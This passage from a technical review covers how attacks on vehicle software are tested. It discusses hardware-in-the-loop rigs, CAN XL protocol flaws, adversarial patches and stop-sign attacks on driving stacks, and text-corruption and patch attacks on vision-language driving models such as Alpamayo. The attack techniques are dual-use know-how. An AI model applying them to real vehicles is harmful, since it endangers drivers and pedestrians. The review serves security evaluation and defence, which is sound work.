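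A simple software bus delivers each message immediately and in order, so no message waits and no ECU drops off the bus. A more detailed network simulator can calculate arbitration and error counts, but it follows the written standard, from which real chips may depart.

Attack data generated from recordings have a similar limitation. *Alleviating Attack Data Scarcity* (2025) describes how the truckmaker Scania turns ordinary CAN logs into attack logs. A program fabricates, alters, suspends or replays messages and adjusts their timing, partly by following patterns from a public set of real attacks. These logs are useful for training intrusion detectors, but their timing comes from the program's rules. On a physical bus, an extra message delays the messages behind it even if the tester didn't anticipate the delay.

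### A driving computer under test

The unit under test can also be the computer that drives the car, such as the NVIDIA Jetson that Yuan and Kurdahi used for *FaultGene*. CARLA runs on a separate workstation and sends the Jetson three or six camera streams over Ethernet at 10 images a second. The Jetson returns control commands 100 times a second, so about nine in ten commands rely on images that the driving stack has already used.

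Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that the equipment costs under $5,000, compared with more than $50,000 for a test car. A HiL rig cannot run faster than real time, and they allow 12 minutes per run including setup, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. By their estimate, *FaultGene*, a language model that writes the test scenarios, cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes, but it does not shorten the runs.

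The rig reproduces late and missing images, cameras that have shifted out of position, and flipped bits in the Jetson's processors. Flipped bits did the least harm in perception, more in planning, and the most in control, whose output goes directly to the steering and brakes.

These are all faults. A security test on the same rig would also need an attack node, for instance on the Ethernet link, and a threat model that specifies whether the attacker can only read the images or can also delay and replace them. A slow connection delays an image without changing its timestamp, so the driving stack can detect that the image is old, but an attacker might change the timestamp too. Hardware faults flip bits at random, whereas an attacker with code on the Jetson could choose which value to change, and change it again after a restart. The tester would also have to record whether the driving stack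 detected the attack and how it recovered.

### How the rig's own delays mislead

Because a HiL rig runs in real time, delays have consequences on it, and this includes delays that the rig itself causes. Suppose the taxi approaches the crossing at 60 km/h, or 16.7 meters per second, and the brake command arrives 50 milliseconds late. During the delay, the taxi travels

$$16.7\ \text{m/s} \times 0.05\ \text{s} \approx 0.83\ \text{m}$$

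This sounds harmless, but consider a taxi that would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it now reaches the pedestrian at

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 8\ \text{m/s}^2 \times 0.83\ \text{m}} \approx 3.6\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 13 km/h.

An attack could cause a 50-millisecond delay, but so could a graphics card that draws an image late or an attack node that copies each message before passing it on. If the tester unplugs the attack node for the comparison run, the delay from the node itself will look like an effect of the attack. It's better to leave the node connected in both runs and have it pass every message through unchanged in the comparison run.

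Rigs can also hide an attack's effect. A real camera needs time to expose, process and transmit an image, and a simulated camera may skip some of these steps. If this saves 50 milliseconds, the taxi has an extra 0.83 meters in which to stop, and an attack that would cause a collision on a road may appear to fail. Testers can check for this by measuring the time from a simulated event to the resulting brake command and comparing it with the same delay in a car. They also need to know how much the delay varies. If it ranges from 0 to 50 milliseconds, the taxi's stopping point will vary by up to 0.83 meters without any attack, and a few runs will not reveal an attack that changes it by less.

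### A lane-keeping controller at Dongfeng

A security assessment published in 2023 tested lane keeping, the function that steers a car along the middle of its lane, on a HiL platform at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng Motor. A host computer ran CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator, to calculate what the car's sensors would report. It sent these values to a real-time computer, which put them on physical CAN buses. The ECU under test ran the software for sensor fusion, decisions and control, and sent its steering commands back to the simulated car, closing the loop.

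The researchers attacked the connection between the host computer and the real-time computer, replacing correct values with false ones. The real-time computer, which acted as the vehicle's gateway, then sent the false values in properly formed CAN messages. The ECU therefore received them from the sender it expected, and the attacker never had to impersonate another device or win arbitration. The tests show what false values do after an ECU has accepted them.

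The team counted 128 cases in all, and its detailed comparison covers three signals: the car's sideways distance from the lane center at a point ahead, its yaw rate (how fast it is turning) and its sideways acceleration. The team attacked each signal in eight ways. Six attacks injected false data, such as noise, pulses or a constant error. Another froze the signal at its most recent value to imitate a denial of service, and the eighth replayed old values.

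To score lane tracking, the researchers used the root mean square of the lateral offset $y_e$ from its target over a period $T$:

$$I_{er}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\int_{t_0-T}^{t_0}\left[y_e(t)-y_{e,\text{ref}}(t)\right]^2dt}$$

Other scores measured comfort, from the sideways acceleration, and stability, from the highest yaw rate. Recovery time was a further measure.

False values for the lateral offset did the most damage overall, affecting tracking, comfort and stability. Freezing that signal harmed tracking more than any other attack did, which makes sense because the controller steers by it. Attacks on sideways acceleration mainly worsened comfort and hardly affected tracking. The system returned to normal within about three seconds after an attack ended.

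The ranking of signals helps a designer decide which ones to protect first, but it depends on the chosen attack strengths, and there is no obvious way to equate an error in distance with an error in yaw rate. Averaging also understates the effect of short attacks. Over the team's 12-second period, a one-meter error lasting one second scores only 0.29 meters, although a car one meter off center may already be in the next lane. The test description gives the length of an attack as one second in one place and ten seconds in another, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

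The comfort score may have risen only because the researchers calculated it from the falsified sideways acceleration signal. The published steering formula has no term for sideways acceleration, so a false value should not change the steering.

The tests also may not represent a commercial system well. The published controller contains only the basic steering algorithm. The researchers left out its functional-safety features, citing lack of space and confidentiality agreements. In a production car, such features might reject an implausible value or return control to the driver. The platform could have tested whether they do, so the omission weakens the study as evidence about production cars. The researchers called for more analysis on real vehicles.

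### Seven flaws in the rules of CAN XL

*A Formal Security Analysis of CAN XL*, presented by Zhaozhou Tang and colleagues at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, used real hardware for a different purpose. CAN XL is the newest version of CAN. Its messages can carry up to 2,048 bytes instead of eight, and with the fastest transceivers it reaches 20 million bits per second, according to the industry association CAN in Automation.

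In a formal analysis, researchers translate a protocol's rules into a mathematical model and state a property that should always hold, for example that an ECU following the rules can't be forced offline. A program then searches for a permitted sequence of events that violates this property. The search can find sequences that nobody would think to try on a bench. But the model may not match the standard, or real chips may behave differently, so researchers still need to confirm on hardware any violation they find in the model.

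Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws, all confirmed in commercial CAN XL hardware. The researchers also carried out attacks on a physical setup that imitates a vehicle network. An attacker who controls one computer on the network could intercept and replace messages, take another computer offline or send different information to different systems. Several of these attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic CAN. CAN XL's rules for sending messages and handling errors also retain every known weakness of the older versions.

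A test result from one chip is normally weak evidence about another, because each manufacturer makes its own mistakes. Here, the harmful behavior follows from the standard itself, so every device that conforms to the relevant rule has the flaw. The hardware tests only had to show that real products follow the standard on these points, so a few devices were enough to support a conclusion about all conforming ones. A flaw in an optional rule, however, affects only devices that use the option.

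For the same reason, a manufacturer can't fully repair such a flaw alone. One company released a fix after the researchers reported bugs in its device, but fixing the flaws in the standard requires changing the standard, and the researchers have proposed some changes.

Earlier work gave reason to expect this result. In 2021, Serag, Bhatia and colleagues built CANOX, a tool that puts a CAN device through different bus and error conditions and flags unexpected behavior, and used it to find three flaws in the existing CAN standard. In a later review, Serag, Tang and colleagues predicted from the text of the CAN XL standard that most of CAN's weaknesses would carry over. They also noted that CAN XL lets an ECU switch off the old error handling, which should stop attackers from forcing it into bus-off but also lets an attacker's own ECU avoid removal. According to an updated version of the review,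 the formal analysis confirmed several of its predictions. The two papers share five authors, so this isn't independent confirmation.

The attacker must already control a computer on the car's internal network, and the study doesn't show how to gain that control. Carmakers might also be able to block some of the attacks by adding message authentication or putting critical ECUs on a separate network. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so the present danger is small and the findings are more useful, because it's much easier to correct a standard before its flaws are in the hardware of millions of cars.

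### Vehicle benches, robots and model cars

All the rigs so far simulate the vehicle's motion, but three other testbeds use real motion. In *From Code to Road*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026) mounted a Volkswagen ID Buzz, a full-size electric van, on a test bench. Ahmad and colleagues used their small robots in a virtual city. In *Development of a cybersecurity evaluation test bed for autonomous self-driving vehicles*, Roberts (2020) built model cars for under €300 and drove them through a miniature town.

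| | Wu and colleagues | Ahmad and colleagues | Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Real drivetrain and steering; the van stays in place | Real, at small scale | Real, at small scale |
| Camera view | CARLA images, plus one real camera | CARLA images | Real camera, miniature streets |
| Car's internal network | Real CAN bus and ECUs | Absent | Absent |
| Attacks | None | None | Seven planned, six carried out |

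Wu and colleagues removed the wheels from a van and connected its axles to machines that resist the motors and steering as a road would. Sensors on the test bench measure the resulting motion, and a virtual copy of the van in CARLA moves to match. Commands from the driving software pass through gateway ECUs to the van's original ECUs, which operate the motor, brakes and steering. A tester could therefore send a forged brake message to a real brake ECU and measure the braking force.

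The bench would be less suitable for testing attacks that slow down the driving software. CARLA runs in synchronous mode and waits for the software, which hides such delays. The physical camera doesn't wait, but it supplied at most five images a second in the braking tests. At that rate, a van traveling at 60 km/h moves 3.3 meters between images. The driving software also runs on a powerful desktop computer that stands in for the van's future central computer, so its delays are a poor guide to those in a production vehicle.

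Each robot in the virtual city has a virtual copy in CARLA, which the simulator keeps at the robot's current position. A roadside coordinator sends the copy's camera and LiDAR data to the robot over the laboratory's Wi-Fi, which also carries the coordinator's traffic messages. Jamming the Wi-Fi to study an attack on vehicle communications would therefore also cut off the robot's camera data. A real car's cameras are wired, so a crash in this test might not happen on the road.

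Roberts's tests on model cars produced some results that apply to full-size vehicles and others that may not. One car was supervised remotely over Wi-Fi, and Roberts cut the connection twice. Both times, the car accelerated off the road and kept pushing against a wall until someone switched off its battery. This shows that the model car had no safe reaction to a lost connection, but a full-size vehicle may well have one. Roberts also found that the messaging software ROS did not authenticate its users. That finding applies to the full-size vehicles in the related project because they ran the same version of ROS.

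Another test had the opposite problem. Roberts projected images onto the road surface, as other researchers had done to deceive cars, and the model car did not react to them. He concluded that the attack was unlikely to succeed in the real world. But the camera's delay was so long that neither of his model cars could detect objects reliably while driving, which forced him to abandon a test with an altered stop sign. A car that can't reliably detect real objects is also unlikely to react to projected ones, so the failed attack gives false confidence that real cars would resist it.

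The experiments also showed how an attack can escape from a testbed. During a malware test, a model car lost its private mobile connection and switched to the university's Wi-Fi, where the malware began scanning for other devices. The university's security team disconnected the car within ten minutes. Testers therefore need to disable fallback connections before they run live malware.

### What HiL can and cannot validate

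HiL is well suited to testing how an ECU treats the messages it receives. To test message authentication, for example, an attack node without the secret key sends forged brake messages and replays old genuine ones, and the monitor shows whether the ECU ignores them. Real hardware matters here because many ECUs have little computing power to spare, and the check must finish in time even on a busy bus. Message space is also limited, as a classic CAN message has 64 bits for data and the software standard AUTOSAR suggests using 24 of them for authentication.

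An ECU that passes this test may still act on false messages from a compromised ECU. Serag, Tang and colleagues explain that ECUs often share a key as a group, so an attacker who takes over one can impersonate the others. A compromised brake ECU can also send false brake values under its own identity, with valid authentication. To include such attackers, the tester has to give the attack node a valid key.

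The same bench can validate how the unit under test reacts to faults. Engineers can stop the steering messages, delay them or fill them with impossible values, and observe whether the unit warns the rest of the vehicle, falls back to a safe mode or continues as normal. They can also measure how quickly it reacts and how long it takes to resume normal operation after a restart or bus-off. These tests deserve more attention. Of the 107 papers on CAN defenses in the review, only five were mainly about keeping communication available, while 88 were mainly about preventing false or altered messages.

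HiL testing cannot establish whether an optical attack on a camera would work in the real world. On most rigs, the camera images come straight from a simulator, so there is no lens to shine a laser into. Pointing a real camera at a screen adds the lens, but the screen then limits the image's brightness and resolution. Flaws in any ECU missing from the bench stay hidden, as they would in a simulation, and an attack can spread only between the ECUs that are physically present.

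The test also leaves out the attacker's route into the car, because the tester plugs the attack node directly into the bus. That route increasingly begins outside the vehicle. The University of Gothenburg's *Your car's weakest spot may not be in the car* reports a shift in software flaws from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it, based on a comparison of 413 automotive flaws reported between 2022 and 2024 with those of the previous decade.

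## Does fooling one component make the vehicle drive dangerously?

Most published attacks on driving software have never been tested on a moving vehicle, even a simulated one. The survey by Shen and colleagues lists 63 attacks and defenses from its 53 papers, and 47 of the 63 (74.6%) were tested only at the component level. For camera object detection, the most popular target, only 7.4% had a system-level test. By contrast, earlier surveys found system-level tests in 100% of papers on drone attacks and 94% of papers on speech recognition attacks.

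### How a driving stack absorbs a missed detection

Suppose the driverless taxi approaches a stop sign with a pattern on it that confuses the object detector. The detector examines each camera frame separately, so it may miss the sign in one frame and find it in the next. The tracker connects these detections over time. In the PASS platform, the tracker starts a track once the detector has found the sign in four frames, and deletes it only after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. During those misses it predicts where the sign should be, and a single detection resets the count. An attack that hides the sign in 39 out of every 40 frames therefore doesn't make the tracker lose it.

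The planner absorbs errors too, because it needs the sign only once the taxi reaches its braking distance. With speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, that distance is $v^2/2a$. To keep the taxi from starting to brake, an attack on an already tracked sign has to hide it without interruption for the two seconds before that point, when the distance $d$ to the stop line is in the range

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \;\le\; d \;\le\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + 2v$$

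The planner in PASS brakes at 3.4 m/s². To keep the car from stopping at the line, an attack would have to hide the sign from about 12 meters to 3 meters away at 10 mph, and from about 53 meters to 26 meters away at 30 mph. A printed pattern that works only at close range would therefore take effect too late at 30 mph.

Closed-loop control gives the vehicle a third chance to recover. The planner recalculates 20 times a second, so a wrong decision lasts a twentieth of a second unless the error recurs. A phantom obstacle in a single frame might make the vehicle brake slightly. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attack on camera detection can succeed in up to 98% of frames without affecting tracking.

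### Three stop-sign attacks in PASS

None of the surveyed studies had tested a stop-sign attack at system level, so Shen and colleagues tried three in PASS. They used the public code for ShapeShifter and rebuilt Robust Physical Perturbations from its description. They couldn't reproduce Seeing Isn't Believing, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign at the rates in the original paper, which ranged from 32% to 94% depending on distance and angle.

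At the component level, all three attacks looked dangerous. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 meters in every condition. At 10 mph, each of the other two made the detector miss the sign in 50 consecutive frames. They were less consistent at higher speeds, where the detector sometimes missed the sign in only about half the frames of their most successful 50-frame stretch.

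In the driving tests, however, only ShapeShifter made the car miss its stop in any of the 45 combinations of speed, light and weather, and only at 10 mph. At 15 to 30 mph, which are more usual speeds on roads with stop signs, the tracker registered the sign before the attack became effective, and the track lasted long enough for the car to stop. When the driving stack also used a map that listed the sign, the car stopped even at 10 mph.

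Two details limit what we can conclude from this about the attacks. The 45 combinations accurately describe the test for only two of them, because light and weather could not affect the third attack's preset miss rates. Also, two of the three attacks failed at 10 mph even though the 50-frame stretches were longer than the 40 misses that delete a track. Their misses presumably came too early or too late to matter, but a score for the best stretch anywhere on the approach does not show when the misses happened.

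### The same question with printed signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put altered, full-size printed signs on a real road and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 meters down to 4 meters. They ran object detectors on the video and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then simulated a car driving toward a stop sign while a program discarded detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and ordinary controllers.

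The tests covered five pairs of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs for each pair at each speed. The car never ran the stop sign, although the attacks' average success rates at the component level ranged from 5.2% to 71.2%. With only ten runs, however, an attack that succeeded in a quarter of all approaches would still fail every time in about one set of runs out of 18.

The lowest component-level figure came from an image supplied by the attack's inventors and tested on a version of the detector that may have differed from theirs. The highest is an average over all nine bands, and the detector in that test, YOLOv2, could not find an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 meters. Averaged in the same way, it missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added less than five percentage points. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*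 (2026) cites this study as showing that attacks with over 70% misdetection can fail to affect driving. That may well be true, but this attack is weak evidence for it.

### A stronger attack on the same car

Wang and colleagues then asked why the attacks had failed, and found two mistakes in how their inventors had optimized the patterns. The first concerned the apparent size of the sign. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears in the camera image with size $s = fL/D$, where $f$ is the focal length. For a car that moves at constant speed $v$ with a camera taking $\eta$ frames a second, the number of frames per unit of apparent size is

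$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}$$

The camera records many more frames in which the sign looks small than frames in which it looks large, so optimizing for all sizes equally, as earlier attacks did, was a mistake. A second mistake was optimizing for distances that don't matter, such as those at which the car can no longer stop in time.

Their redesigned attack, SysAdv, corrects both by using the realistic distribution of sizes and concentrating on the range between the braking distance and the farthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign. In one case, this raised the detector's miss rate between 15 and 20 meters from 12.7% to 94%. Across the six combinations of attack and speed that they compared, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%, with individual results ranging from 10% to 100%. Either correction alone gave only 20% to 28%.

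The detectors, tracker, planner and brakes were the same as in the first experiment. That experiment had therefore shown only that the driving stack resisted weak attacks, designed without a driving stack in mind. Anyone who had stopped there could have wrongly concluded that the stack resisted stop-sign attacks in general, or that the vehicle was safe.

The original attacks sometimes caused violations too. Wang and colleagues repeated one test at 35 mph with other settings, including those of Apollo and Autoware.AI, whose trackers delete an object after only six and five missed detections, respectively. On average, the original attack caused violations in 18% of runs and SysAdv in 98%. All of the original attack's violations occurred when the car braked gently. A car braking gently from 35 mph has to start about 36 meters before the line, and at that distance this detector found even an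 ordinary sign in only about a quarter of frames.

They also tested a T-shirt with a pattern that hides its wearer from the detector. The original shirt, designed without their corrections, led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47% of runs, and the redesigned one in 82%. The finding that published attacks had no effect on driving was therefore specific to stop signs and the chosen settings. SysAdv also has limits, since its designers knew the detector's internal workings and tested the driving only in simulation.

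### Misses that come in runs

Both studies simulated at least some misses by discarding detections at random, frame by frame. This makes the important assumption that misses are independent from one frame to the next.

Take one of the failed attacks, Seeing Isn't Believing on the detector YOLOv3. At 30 mph, the car in the 2023 study needs about 15 meters to stop, so the band from 15 to 20 meters is the last in which it can still detect the sign in time. It crosses this band in

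$$\frac{5\ \text{m}}{13.4\ \text{m/s}} \approx 0.37\ \text{s}$$

which is about seven frames at 20 frames a second. The detector found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames there, so the chance of a miss was 9.6%. If the misses are independent, the chance of seven in a row is

$$0.096^7 \approx 7.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 7.5 in 100 million. On this calculation the attack is hopeless.

But at 30 mph the car moves only 67 centimeters between frames. The sign has almost the same size, angle and lighting in consecutive frames, so whatever made the detector miss it once will probably still be there. In the table, the average miss rate stays at 9.6% and only the chance that one miss follows another changes.

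| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of seven misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 9.6% (independent) | 0.0000075% |
| 50% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 9.6% |

At 90%, the attack would hide the sign throughout the band in about one approach in 20, nearly 700,000 times as often as under independence. A detector could have the same average score in both cases. Since a tracker deletes a sign only after a run of misses, the average score from the component test isn't enough to predict how often the tracker would delete the sign. Seven misses in a row can't be more likely than a single miss, so the attack would still fail in at least nine approaches out of ten.

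For SysAdv, the assumption matters less when the detector misses nearly every frame. It could matter more in intermediate cases, such as the one with a 10% violation rate. Testers could avoid the problem by replaying the recorded hits and misses in their original order, at the simulated car's frame rate and speed.

Some evidence from simulated runs involves vision-language models, which combine image recognition with a language model and can recommend driving actions in words. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models in CARLA, with adversarial images on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a highway billboard. The models recommended unsafe actions, such as accelerating toward the pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack.

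The longest unbroken run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or about three seconds, since the frames were half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a filter that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have stopped these failures. This is a serious problem for the assumption that perception mistakes are short-lived, which *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as common in safety designs.

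The study is weaker evidence that misses cluster. Each approach had only 8 to 12 frames. If each of 10 frames had an independent 75% chance of a miss, the longest run of misses would average about five. The observed runs are longer, but this may be partly because the attacks worked best at medium distances. The study also counts recommendations rather than collisions, so it can't show how often a car would have hit the pedestrian.

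### Trackers that pass errors on

A tracker filters out errors that flicker, but an error that changes smoothly looks like real motion, and an attacker can design for that. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern for a vehicle's bodywork that looks different from different angles. As the victim's car approaches, the detector's error in locating the camouflaged vehicle grows, from 0.31 to 0.63 to 0.91 meters in one example. The tracker treats this drift as movement toward the victim's path, and the victim's car brakes hard.

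False data from other vehicles can have a similar effect. In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data so each can detect objects outside its own view. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) first measured an attack on recorded drives, then repeated it in closed-loop CARLA, where the victim car perceived, planned and drove in every frame. The victim braked for no reason on nine of 12 roads it had crossed normally without the attack, and lost about half its speed within a second.

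Hiding a real obstacle was harder. When the attack shifted the apparent position of a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane, the victim braked late in four of ten cases. In the worst case, it was still moving at 22 km/h with a tenth of a second left before impact. The sample is small, but the results measure how the vehicle drove, and they show that the same attack method can be better at causing needless stops than collisions.

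### Driving models without a separate tracker

Results from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the idea that camera errors reach the brakes and steering more easily in end-to-end models. The idea is plausible because many of these models have no list of tracked objects.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-meter route in CARLA. The tests simulated three attacks on the cameras: blur caused by sound, colored stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that add ghost objects. The LiDAR and other sensors kept working. Performance was measured with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offense, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle.

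Transfuser scored a perfect 100 without an attack and 0.13 when every frame was blurred. Blurring one frame in 11, or about two a second, still reduced the score to 36. A tracker that reacts only after 40 consecutive misses would ignore such brief errors if they affected only detection. This suggests that end-to-end models can be vulnerable to attacks that a modular stack would withstand.

The scores are noisy because Sahu and colleagues used a single route. Transfuser scored 1.1 with ghost objects in every fourth frame, but 23 with them in every frame. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but 100 in three of its 18 attacked settings. One collision with another vehicle can reduce a score from 100 to 60, so a difference of that size may come from the traffic on one run. A score close to zero doesn't always indicate a crash. Under the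 strongest interference, Transfuser got stuck after about three meters with no recorded offense.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, a separate part that limits what the model may do. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined such parts more directly in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*. They used printed-style patches in CARLA to attack three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. The attacker knew the learned model inside each program but not the rules around it.

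Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Wong and colleagues report steering results for two of them, TCP and NEAT, and patches designed to steer the car out of its lane failed on both. The patches changed the direction the learned model predicted, but both programs compare the predicted path with the next navigation point and follow the navigation point if the two differ too much. They also use a conventional controller to convert the path into steering. When Wong and colleagues switched off the rules in TCP, the same attack pushed the car out of its lane. They calculate that, with the rules on, steering attacks are impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

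A system labeled end-to-end can therefore still have parts that absorb errors, but it is less clear how far this protection goes. The navigation rule depends on an unspoofed satellite position, which the threat model guaranteed by limiting the attacker to altering a surface in the scene. An attacker who could also spoof satellite navigation might use the rule to misdirect the car. The test also favored the patches, since Wong and colleagues disabled the simulator's lighting effects on them.

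Driving models that output their reasoning in words give attackers another component to fool, often without a matching change in the driving. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, which produce a short explanation along with a planned path. The attack corrupted only the text input, using scrambled words, odd capitals and wrong characters, and left the camera images unchanged. In a closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded scenes, it made the cars deviate substantially from their normal driving in 72% of scenes for the first model and 48% for the second. Collisions, off-road driving and wrong-lane driving also increased, but these percentages count path deviations rather than crashes.

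The model's explanations did not reliably reflect its driving. In separate open-loop tests, Teymoorianfard and colleagues changed the first model's stated reasoning in more than three quarters of cases, but the collision rate in the successful attacks was slightly lower than without an attack. Large changes in the path sometimes came with hardly any change in the explanation. A tester who scored only the text would have reported a severe attack even though collisions had not increased, and would have missed some attacks that changed the path. A simple program that corrects spelling and removes stray characters greatly reduced the attacks' success rates, although it wouldn't help against an attack on the images.

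The definition of success can also be too generous. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested physical patches against four end-to-end planners on recorded drives. On one drive, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against all four, but a randomly patterned patch also scored 100% against one of them without changing the collision rate. The random patch is a useful control because it shows how much of a success rate comes from the scoring rule. Over many drives, the patch designed to cause collisions raised the share of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for the most vulnerable planner, DiffusionDrive.

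A test that records only collisions can also miss a successful attack. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack meant to bring a vehicle to a destination the attacker chooses while its driving still looks normal. A vehicle in front of the victim steers it there by displaying changing patterns on a screen. *Beyond Crash* tested the attack in a closed-loop simulator and on a small model car, and counted a run as successful only if the victim reached the chosen destination.

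## How closely do testbed results match physical driving?

Nearly all the missed stops and collisions described so far happened in simulators. To find out whether they would also happen on a road, researchers have to run the same test in a simulator and with a physical vehicle, then compare the results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports such a comparison using a small car, without any attacks.

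### One car, tested four ways

The vehicle was a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, fitted with a camera and a depth sensor with a five-meter range. It drove on indoor tracks a few meters across while motion-capture cameras recorded its position 100 times a second. A simulator reproduced the car and each track, using photographs of the real floor as textures.

The SiL runs used only the simulator, and the physical runs used only the real car and track. In the ViL runs, the simulator computed all the sensor data for the real car's measured position. In the mixed-reality runs, the simulator only inserted virtual obstacles into the car's real sensor data.

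The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on camera images from 50 real laps in the first room. The modular system grouped the depth sensor's points into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it.

The team used three courses. The easy one had two obstacles on straight sections, with plenty of time to react. The hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third was in a different room, with thinner lane markings and an unfamiliar background. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. For the first two courses, the team made at least five physical runs and continued until at least four had succeeded, then made the same number of runs in each of the other modes. The table gives the number of failures.

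| System and course | Physical | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

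On the easy course all four modes agreed, so a team that tested only there could have concluded that its simulator was accurate. On the hard course the simulator was too pessimistic about the end-to-end system, which left the lane in every SiL run and in no physical run. It was too optimistic about the modular system, which had no failures in simulation and four on the real track. In the new room the simulator was instead too optimistic about the end-to-end system, missing all three physical failures. A tester therefore can't correct for such a simulator by assuming that its results generally err in one direction.

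The ViL runs suggest that the simulated images are a more likely cause of the false alarm than the simulated car's steering. In separate tests with identical commands, the simulated car turned left in a circle with a radius about 45% smaller than the real car's, which could have taken it out of the lane. But the real car did the steering in the ViL runs, and the end-to-end system still failed all five times. The network had learned only from real images. On a common measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

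The modular system failed twice in ViL, once by hitting a different obstacle from the one it hit in the physical runs and once by leaving the lane in a different part of the track. The number of failures alone would therefore make ViL seem closer to the physical results than it was. In mixed reality, the system had two collisions and two lane departures, as in the physical runs, and the collisions happened in the same place.

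### Perfect obstacle positions

The modular system's four physical failures could have come from its perception, its planner or the car's motion. To separate these, the team bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, both in SiL and on the real track. All eight physical runs then succeeded, as did all eight simulated ones. The simulated car's path also moved much closer to the real one, with the gap shrinking from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. (This is the Fréchet distance, the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, with neither ever turning back.)

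The planner and the car were the same as before, so the failures must have started in perception. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco attribute them to obstacles that came into view late. The simulated depth sensor supplied cleaner data, which hid the problem.

Security testers could use the same method. If an attack makes a car crash, they can repeat the run with true obstacle positions, and if the crash disappears, the attack works through perception. The experiment also shows that simulators can miss failures if they always supply true positions to save computing time. Such a simulator would have missed all of this car's failures on the hard course, which happened without an attacker.

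### How much can eight runs show?

With so few runs, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the end-to-end system were equally likely to fail the hard course in SiL and on the real track, five failures in ten runs could be distributed in 252 equally likely ways. Only two of these put all the failures in SiL or all on the real track, a probability of 0.8%, so the false alarm is well supported. For the modular system, the same calculation gives 7.7%, both when comparing SiL with the real track and when comparing physical runs with and without perfect positions. These results are weaker evidence of a real difference.

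The match between mixed reality and the physical runs is also less precise than it looks. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16% to 84%. Even if the true rate were 50% in both modes, the two counts would be equal only about one time in five. The evidence supports the claim that mixed reality came much closer than SiL, but not that it predicts the failure rate exactly.

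A lack of failures is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the simulator were perfect and the modular system had passed all eight runs in it. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

A car that fails almost one run in three would pass eight in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to this course. The calculation assumes that the runs vary independently. In a simulator that repeats every run exactly, eight runs provide no more information than one.

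The experiment also has limits that more runs would not remove. The vehicle was a model car driven indoors, and its end-to-end network was trained in a single room, so it may have been unusually sensitive to unfamiliar images. The researchers say their simple graphics may have widened the gap, but they expect similar problems, of a different size, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. All the driving software ran on the same workstation in every mode, which removed differences in computing delay. The modular system got its position from the motion-capture cameras, so the comparison does not cover localization errors.

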